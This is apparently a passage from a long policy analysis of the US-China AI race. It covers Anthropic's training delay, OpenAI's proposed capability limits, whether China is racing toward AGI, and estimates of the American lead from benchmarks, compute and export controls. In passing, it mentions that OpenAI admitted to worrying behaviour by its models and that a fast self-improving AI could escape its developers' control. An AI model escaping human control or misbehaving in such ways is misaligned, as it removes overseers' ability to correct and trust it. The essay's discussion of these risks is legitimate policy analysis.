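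Two or three days is about 1 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. By this estimate, Anthropic's training delay barely reduced America's lead, but it also gained very little time. The delay may still have been worthwhile, because Anthropic meant to use the six weeks partly to better protect its weights, and a theft could shrink the lead far more than the delay did. Investors don't seem to have thought the delay would cost Anthropic much. Parekh noted that its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day.

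### The employees' statement and OpenAI's limits

Employees of frontier AI companies called for "pacing the frontier" before Amodei did, in a July 2026 statement of that name. His September essay linked to the statement's website. Four days before the essay, posts by former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon about how dangerously AI development was accelerating had spread widely, according to Shultz.

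Unlike Amodei, who could let in evaluators and postpone a training run, the employees could not commit their companies to anything. But their statement makes it harder to dismiss the call for a slower pace as Anthropic's marketing strategy. Many people at these companies own shares in them, and a slowdown could make those shares worth less. The employees also had less to gain than a chief executive from looking responsible in front of Congress.

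OpenAI made its own proposal a few hours after Part 2 came out. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise the limits only as they proved their safeguards. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. The company also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Both the proposal and the pause contrast sharply with OpenAI's warnings about China in March 2025.

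Parekh observes that OpenAI, unlike Amodei, named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. The two plans would also use up the lead at different rates. A waiting period slows American developers without stopping them. Under OpenAI's limits, a developer that reaches the limit stops advancing until it has proved its safeguards, while a Chinese developer that hasn't accepted the limit continues at full speed, so an eight-month lead would be gone in eight months. OpenAI's plan therefore depends more on quick safety research, or on Chinese developers accepting the same limits.

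### Whether companies would spend the lead on safety

A longer lead gives developers time, but it doesn't make them use that time for safety. A leading company can also use its position to attract customers and money, buy more chips and go faster. In Part 2, Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts safer practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works better for the company in front, but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

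Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor tradeoff. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, and that its competitors follow it in both. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The delay and the release pause support him to some extent, but if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by less than a week, Anthropic has so far used very little of its lead for safety.

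Competition between American companies makes this problem worse. America may lead China by 6 to 12 months, but no American company leads the others by nearly that much. If Anthropic alone slowed down for six months, OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it long before Moonshot did. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others slow down instead, even if all of them would accept a rule that bound everyone. This is why Amodei's second step requires an agreement and he now wants a law.

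Shultz doubts that American developers are as careful as the argument requires. He calls Amodei's claim that they are carefully preventing alignment risks "patently untrue", and notes that OpenAI had just admitted to six more examples of worrying behavior by its models. He also says Amodei gave no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about these risks. If Chinese developers were about as careful as American ones, falling behind them would be less of a safety risk. Amodei would still have his military reason for staying ahead, but that reason would apply whether or not anyone used the lead to slow down.

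### Who would set the pace

In September 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, had a lot to gain from a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position benefits if its competitors slow down too, because they are less likely to overtake it. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

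He also objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors can change what a bank does because the government can impose serious penalties on it. METR can report what it finds at Anthropic, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run.

Amodei partly answers this objection in Part 2, where he proposes that the government set the pace and have the power to block training, including Anthropic's. But until Congress creates a regulator with that power, Anthropic decides how long it waits and when it starts training again.

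That regulator would be hard to build. Someone would have to decide how capable a model is, whether its safeguards are good enough and whether a company has evaded the rules, and no American agency has the authority or staff to do all this for every frontier developer. Lifland thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. He still wants the government to be able to block models, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. But he would prefer to pace development by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which seems easier to enforce because counting chips is easier than judging whether a model is safe. The SAFE AI Act, which includes a speed limit, is still a draft.

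Until there is a law, companies could try to agree on a pace themselves, but an agreement among competitors to hold back products may break antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to release models more slowly could also keep prices high and new competitors out. But if companies can discuss safety but can't agree on limits, each will still be afraid to slow down first. A narrow exemption supervised by the government might work, although it would require more oversight than the companies have now.

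### A deal with China

American developers can slow down only for as long as their lead lasts, which may be far too short. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead is much shorter than that. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risks. This may be their most important disagreement, because if Lifland is right, no plausible chip policy would give American developers enough time without China's cooperation.

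The AI Futures Project therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. That fallback is close to Amodei's plan. They differ mainly on whether America should stop before it has an agreement. Stopping first would use up some of the lead with no guarantee of anything in return.

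Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that America be ready to throttle China's AI development and use that threat to get a deal under which both countries slow down.

This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan, which would keep export controls in place while America sought China's cooperation. If the controls stay whatever China does, China would be agreeing to slow down while America kept its advantage in chips. Under the proposed trade, America would have to be willing to relax its pressure on China in return for a slowdown. That could shorten America's lead, but America would also need less of a lead, since China would no longer be moving at full speed. The trade still requires strong controls at the start, because China would concede little to escape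 controls that didn't hurt it. Both plans would therefore tighten controls now, but they differ on whether to give any of them up later.

Amodei's defenders could say that giving up controls is risky because China might cheat. Chips delivered to China are hard to take back, and a Chinese lab could secretly resume full-speed research. Easing the controls in stages, as inspectors confirmed that China was complying, would reduce that risk, but only if China let the inspectors in.

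Widening the lead could also make China more aggressive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window." He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that said Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. They would be more likely to do so if they expected America to use its lead against them. An American offer to slow down together might reassure them, but it would be less convincing if America were tightening its chip controls at the same time.

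The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. Before a session planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged them to share their fears about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate the pace of its development, though it did not expect a treaty. That month the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but would not slow development. Amodei praised the steps.

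Amodei told CBS News in September that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, according to Shultz. Such a treaty would be easier to agree on than a limit on the speed of AI development, because neither government wants terrorists to have these weapons and the ban wouldn't slow either country's AI progress much.

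## The case that there is no such race

Amodei's plan for slowing down and most of the objections to it assume that Chinese developers are trying to build the most powerful AI first. Some researchers who study China think this assumption is wrong. The best known is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of frontier AI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and largely remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, as quoted in Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues' *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

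In September 2025 he and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that some competition in AI between the US and China is inevitable. But they reject the idea that both governments are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the belief that whoever gets it first will dominate everyone else. They think the race to AGI is between American companies.

The critics claim that China's government isn't trying to reach AGI first, that American companies promoted the race story because it helped them, and that believing the story could make it true. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can profit from a true story, and China could start racing for reasons unrelated to what Americans say.

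Much of this case comes from a small group of people. *When the Chips are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies used the race story to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One co-author wrote Transformer's history of the argument, which draws heavily on the paper, and another edits Transformer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach similar conclusions but cite both of Ó hÉigeartaigh's papers for them. These works therefore do not independently confirm each other.

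They also rely on what governments and companies say and do openly, so they could miss a secret program. Rendall and colleagues write that China isn't obviously racing, "at any rate in public".

### What Chinese policy asks for

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the country's most detailed AI policy in August 2025. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* calls for faster adoption of AI in nearly every industry and part of society by 2035, but never mentions AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI could do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years, and that the initiative continues that approach.

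China's AI+ policy is about adoption, so its omission of AGI is only weak evidence that the government doesn't want AGI. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* reports that Gong Ke, a Chinese professor who discussed AI+ at Davos, said the omission showed where the government put its emphasis, not that it failed to understand AGI's importance.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, does mention AGI. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and several other technologies, it tells the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A LessWrong post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The plan sets no deadline for AGI. The government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI, and Johanna Costigan concludes in DigiChina's *Forum*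 (2026) that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing but isn't staking the country's future on it.

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Whether that is right depends on the translation, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is much less ambitious than a machine that matches people at most mental work. The same term appears once in the 2017 national AI plan, according to the newsletter High Capacity. Its appearance in a five-year plan may still matter more, because these plans usually affect how officials earn promotion, as a commenter on LessWrong argued.

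Chinese leaders' behavior also gives the critics some support. At a Washington event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI hadn't already done more damage to relations with China. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard what American labs were saying, he would find America's lead nearly intolerable. The American Enterprise Institute (2025) thought the question showed how differently the two countries see AI, since Chinese policymakers care much more about getting it widely used soon. Xi may not believe the American labs' predictions.

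More recent evidence comes from the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which Xi addressed for the first time. He promoted open-source AI and a new international organization, with 29 founding members, to help developing countries use the technology. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

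Two of their other findings fit the critics' case less well. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and its valuation is based on the expectation of long-term government support. Chinese authorities were also reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Governments often hold back technology they think gives them an advantage. But lab leaders at the conference said nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their weights, so the limits being considered may have been narrow, or officials may have disagreed about them.

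### Computing power, money and scientific opinion

A state that wanted AGI quickly would probably concentrate its best chips in a few places. Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to do this, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

The Five-Year Plan complicates that claim. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in DigiChina that the plan continues work on a national network to pool computing power and send jobs to data centers with spare capacity. She thinks the aim is to get more out of the chips China already has, because export controls make new ones hard to buy. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society adds that the plan explores building "ultra-large" computing clusters, but it also aims to make computing cheaper for small and medium-sized companies.

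China is pooling computing power, but apparently not for a single AGI project. Sharing out spare capacity is very different from giving one lab a huge number of chips. But the large clusters could eventually train frontier models, so instead of saying that China isn't pooling computing power, the critics should now say that it hasn't concentrated that power on AGI.

They also point to a spending gap. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the countries because it leaves out state banks and large Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, that can pay for AI from their existing businesses. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI and robotics. American companies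 are still spending far more on data centers than Chinese companies are.

Low spending could also mean either that Chinese companies don't want to bet everything on AGI or that they want to but lack the chips. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, favors the second explanation, citing Chinese executives who blame chip shortages. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, combined the two explanations. She told Transformer that China's focus on adoption suits a country with strong industry, plenty of industrial data and many mid-level engineers, but fewer advanced chips and less money than America.

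If Ng is right, China is holding back partly because of export controls. The claim that China isn't racing is therefore not enough to justify relaxing the controls, because China might race harder if it had more chips.

Some Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley about how to build AGI. The usual approach there is to train language models with more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this will work. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, both think AGI will have to interact with the physical world. That could explain why China invests so much in robots. But Zhu's state-backed institute exists to pursue AGI, so his doubts about the American method don't show that he or his government has given up on the goal.

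### The evidence that China wants AGI

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation makes the fullest case against the critics in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). He argues that Beijing sees no need to choose between spreading AI and building better models. Adoption brings in money and political support, while research gives China technology that foreigners cannot cut off. He cites Xi's call in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

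Johnson also found many local programs. The city of Beijing helped set up Zhu's institute in 2020 and published measures for AGI in 2023. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held AGI competitions that year, and Shanghai launched an AGI program in April 2025.

This shows that Chinese officials are interested in AGI, but not that they are racing to get it first. Anhui's competition rewarded applications of AI, and some winners could get subsidies if they moved to the province, which looks like ordinary local industrial policy. Johnson also argues that the AI+ Initiative made AGI a national benchmark, although the document never uses the term. He treats its targets for agents and large models as steps toward AGI. They may be, but officials could want agents in factories without planning to build superintelligence.

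Company leaders are more direct. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI. They may be exaggerating to attract investors, as the critics say American executives do, but the critics should then be equally skeptical of both.

Chinese leaders could also change their minds as AI improves. They adopted the Five-Year Plan in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which changed minds in Washington about AI's dangers. The plan is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to such a model. The July conference is better evidence, and it suggests that their approach hadn't changed much by then.

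Competition between companies can also matter without any government plan. Moonshot didn't need a national AGI program to release Kimi K3, and a Chinese model that could break into American power grids would be dangerous whatever the Chinese government intended. The critics are strongest against the claim that China is rushing toward AGI to dominate the world, but have much less to say against the claim that Chinese models could catch up and do harm.

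These arguments also do little to rebut the Trump White House's idea of the race. Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and he measures success by market share. China is competing for market share too. Its government wants Chinese models to lead the world's open-source AI and is courting developing countries. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, also writing in DigiChina, sees striking similarities between the Five-Year Plan and Trump's AI Action Plan, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to develop and spread it faster.

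### Who gained from the race story

The critics have good evidence that the race story was useful to American companies. Soon after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale and the software company Palantir had both won large Pentagon contracts while warning about China. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

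OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 filing to the White House. As early as 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that what he said was a sales pitch.

Other people who warned about the race also had money or jobs connected to it. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centers and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who helped write the AI Action Plan, had been a managing director at Scale.

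This evidence shows who benefited and how they argued, but not what they believed. Transformer accepts that some of them were sincere, and Aschenbrenner may have invested in data centers because he believed his own essays. It is also hard to tell how much the argument changed policy, because officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Several of the people behind Biden's chip controls came from research groups rather than companies that stood to profit.

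The critics have connections of their own, and Transformer discloses some. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks. The foundation also supports the center where the article's author is a resident journalist. It funded two of the research organizations the article says helped shape Biden's policy, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. The article is more credible because it criticizes a network that its funder paid for. But people who worry about catastrophic risks also have a reason to want the race story discredited, since opponents of safety rules use it so often.

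### How the story could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous mainly because he thinks it could be self-fulfilling. American officials who think China is racing may restrict its access to chips and loosen safety rules at home. Chinese officials may then decide that America is trying to dominate them, and spend more on AGI or develop it in secret. Americans would take that as proof they had been right. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to protect itself look like threats to another.

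Rendall and colleagues fear that a real race would leave less time to make AI safe and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. A race could also make officials accept more danger. Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has already written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was ordering the military to adopt AI, not to build superintelligence, but the same reasoning could apply to both.

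There is some evidence that American policy has made China more competitive. Triolo says the previous Five-Year Plan, written before the main chip controls, treated AI as part of ordinary modernization. The new one puts more emphasis on security and on ending China's dependence on foreign technology. American chip controls are a likely cause, which would make the US government's actions more responsible for the change than the story companies told about a race. The change has also been toward self-reliance, which isn't the same as a rush to AGI.

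Chinese leaders also used competitive language before the controls. In 2018 Xi told officials to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). American alarm about China's AI plans had begun in 2017, so each side could say it was responding to the other.

If talk of a race can start one, the critics' claim about China's aims could go out of date. Their evidence is mostly from 2025 and the first half of 2026 and would need checking again after every major change in American policy. Rendall and colleagues point out that America hasn't raced consistently either, since a government determined to win wouldn't keep loosening its chip controls.

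### What the winner would get

A narrower objection is that people who want to win the race rarely explain what they would win. Bauschard asks what China would be able to do with a lead. He wants to know whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will outlast the next model release.

His example of a lead that would matter is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. But that is a gap in cyber defense, which America could have even if its models topped every general ranking.

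Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey its government. This is unfair to Amodei, who considered both possibilities.

Some people have said what they think the winner of the race would get. Aschenbrenner expected a decisive military advantage, and Krishnan wants market share. These are different goals, so anyone who cites "the race" ought to say which one they mean.

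Even a clear victory might not last. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks what America would gain by reaching AGI a year or two before China if it then let China catch up. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar argument, noting that America couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. To make its lead permanent, America would have to stop China from building AGI. Aschenbrenner hoped to negotiate from strength, but Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China wouldn't start a war to prevent American superintelligence, and would then either give in or be defeated with acceptable losses.

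Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that AI would be a race with a finish line only if it began improving itself so fast that the first country to reach some threshold left all the others behind, perhaps overnight. But its developers would then have no time to find and fix its faults, and would probably lose control of it. If AI improves more slowly, coming second would be a disadvantage but not a final defeat.

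Anthropic's forecast falls between these cases, with AI improving itself fast enough for a lead to grow but slowly enough for careful developers to stay in control. That is possible, and it would give America a good reason to stay ahead, but AI would have to improve within a fairly narrow range of speeds.

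## How large the lead is and what each policy would do to it

Researchers can measure the gap between American and Chinese models whether or not Beijing is racing to build AGI. Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind. "Lead" here means that gap, except in discussions of computing power or adoption. A policy that delays American developers by a week would hardly change a lead of that size, but a six-month delay could end it. People who cite China for or against a policy rarely say how long a delay it would cause.

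### The gap between the best models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, published one of the most careful estimates of the US lead in May 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard test sets) covering cyberattacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine weren't public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained on their answers. CAISI also committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 look bad.

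To turn scores into months, CAISI used a method from school exams that assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100 percent as ability rises above difficulty. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, counting each of the five fields equally. It then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The Chinese line reached any given level about eight months after the American line.

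A lead of a few months can mean a big difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times better. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek rated its model more highly than CAISI did. According to CAISI, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report made V4 look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. But as the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, pointed out, DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that V4 was about three to six months behind. So DeepSeek and CAISI disagree over whether the gap is three to six months or eight. CAISI works for a government that wants to be ahead, so its estimate calls for some caution, but it published its method and reproduced one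 of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. It found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind US models on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The average is more reliable than the figure for any one model. For example, Epoch gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max a score of 145, with a margin of error from about 140 to 153. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, and its GPT-5.2, from that December, both scored within that range.

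The gap also depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute tested only open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese, and only on cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model nearly seven months older.

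AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten American models at front-end coding that month, but it scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 could therefore be cited as evidence that China is catching up or that America has a comfortable lead.

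The newest estimates are a little higher. In November 2026, Dan Wang, a writer on China, put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Later that month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Parekh described the lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months. That probably exaggerates the change, since CAISI had already put the lead at eight months in May.

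Some of these differences come from how researchers calculate the gap. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a researcher can compare it with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a trend line. Comparing it with a single model overstates or understates the gap, depending on which model the researcher picks. CAISI used trend lines, and AISI looked for the closest match.

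Other estimates don't measure the gap in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had found the two countries close to parity. CAISI's results show how the two countries can be close on some tests while America leads by eight months. On three mathematics benchmarks, V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5, but both models got nearly everything right, so there was little room for a gap. On the two benchmarks that weren't public, V4 scored 44 and 46 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored 78 and 79.

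### Computing power and adoption

America's lead in computing power is much larger. Wang says America has roughly seven times as much as China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centers for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images, because the heat a data center gives off shows how much power its computers use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

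A data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, appeared to have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, around 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. The researchers found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it doesn't seem to be an unusually weak example. They expect it to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

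China is unlikely to close the gap with its own chips soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, which is consistent with the 4 percent that Anthropic cited. A shortage of fast memory accounts for much of the gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory supply to go from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories make more. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period.

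American models are less far ahead than the country's advantage in computing power would suggest. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years, but the measured gap is smaller. Alexander says most advances in one country soon spread to the other, sometimes by theft, and Wang says distillation has kept Chinese labs close. American computing power is also split among several competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers.

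RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. They did not, by either Epoch's or CAISI's measure. RAND's other point, that America could keep a large advantage in computing power even if Chinese models caught up, still holds. A country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model and so get more work out of it.

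Adoption is harder to measure, and it can move in the opposite direction from the other two. Data centers full of American chips now run Chinese models, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026). Each one adds to America's share of the chip market while helping Chinese models spread. Sriram Krishnan's idea of counting tokens would require deciding whether to credit them to the chipmaker or the model developer.

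### What chip sales and smuggling would do

Chip policy probably affects the lead more than anything else in the debate. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, America would add 10 times as much, and if it also sold China the best-value chip then under discussion, about twice as much.

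Alexander's rule that a tenfold computing advantage is worth one to two years allows a rough comparison between these figures and other policies. By that rule, a fall in the advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten America's lead by about 8 to 17 months, and ending the smuggling would lengthen it by about 6 to 12. These numbers overstate the effect on the gap between models, because that gap is smaller than one would expect from America's computing power and because new chips only add to the ones each country already has. They do show that chip policy could change the lead by months.

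The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if America exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would get more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Actual sales may be far smaller, partly because Beijing also restricts its companies' purchases of Nvidia chips to make them buy Chinese ones. If so, allowing sales would do less harm than projected.

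Trade data suggest that $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. At the price Anthropic gave for H100s, that would buy about 130,000 of them, about 1.5 times the estimated capacity at Horinger. Alexander puts the budget of the bureau responsible for stopping smuggling at about $50 million a year, so enforcement may be one of the cheapest ways to lengthen the lead.

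The main case for selling chips to China concerns the long run, so it depends on how soon Huawei could catch up. Somala and Bye think export controls restrict what Huawei most needs in order to expand, and that Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to catch up. If they are right, selling chips would give up months of the lead now to prevent a problem many years away.

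### What theft and distillation would do

As Leopold Aschenbrenner warned, China could close the whole gap almost at once by stealing the weights of America's best model. America would then regain some of its lead as its developers built better models. Nobody has published a good estimate of how likely such a theft is, so its expected effect on the lead is very uncertain.

The effect of distillation on the lead may become clearer in 2027. In November 2026, Washington and the American labs moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at once, as Parekh described. If distillation or rented chips explain much of China's progress, the gap should widen as Chinese developers release models trained without them. But it will be hard to tell which of the three measures was responsible.

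The nine-month estimates can't reflect that crackdown, because the rule on renting chips took effect only days before those articles came out, and the models people were comparing had finished training well before then. Nine months may turn out to be right, but the figure is partly a forecast.

### What safety rules cost

Alexander makes the fullest estimate of how much safety laws would affect the lead. He wrote in 2025, when the main examples were California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

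He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test models for catastrophic dangers, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and that a big company might pay $25 million for the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delays would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for the laws he expected safety advocates to ask for next, on outside audits and tracking chips' locations.

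If training costs 2 percent more, a developer that could have trained a model 10 times larger than China's can train one about 9.8 times larger. Astral Codex Ten's rule for converting computing power into time puts that loss at three to six days. Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, favored selling chips to China, which would shrink the lead far more.

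The 1 percent figure is the weakest part of this estimate, because it comes from unnamed people and nobody has measured it. Alexander considers what would happen if there were ten such rules, each ten times as expensive as he estimates. Together they would double the cost of training, which by the same conversion would set America back about four to seven months, or most of its lead.

His estimate also covers only money, and delay may matter more. A developer can't always make up for a month spent waiting for approval by spending more. None of the laws he discussed required such a wait, but his calculation is the wrong one for several later proposals that would, including Dario Amodei's waiting periods and Senator Schiff's bill to require approval before release.

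There is better evidence that rules can do economic harm when they apply to many small companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store before and after Europe's privacy law took effect. It found that the law led about a third of existing apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half. Neither side has comparable measurements of the effects of AI safety rules.

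That study is a good reason to worry about laws like Colorado's original one on algorithmic discrimination. Alexander shares the worry because he thinks China's best chance is to put AI to use faster than America does, and that such laws slow American adoption. The study is much weaker evidence about SB 53, which mainly affects a few large companies. So a state law can hurt America's lead in adoption without affecting the gap between the best models, and counting state AI bills, as OpenAI and Adam Thierer did, can't show which of the two the bills would affect.

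SB 53 has not visibly slowed anyone since it took effect in January 2026. American developers released six models within three months that spring, and the lead was about eight months in May, slightly above Epoch's earlier average. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed, but probably not because SB 53 slowed American developers, since their models were making record jumps in cyber ability at the time. A small effect is still possible, because the loss of a few days that Alexander's estimate predicts would be far too small to see in data like these.

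### China's rules for its own developers

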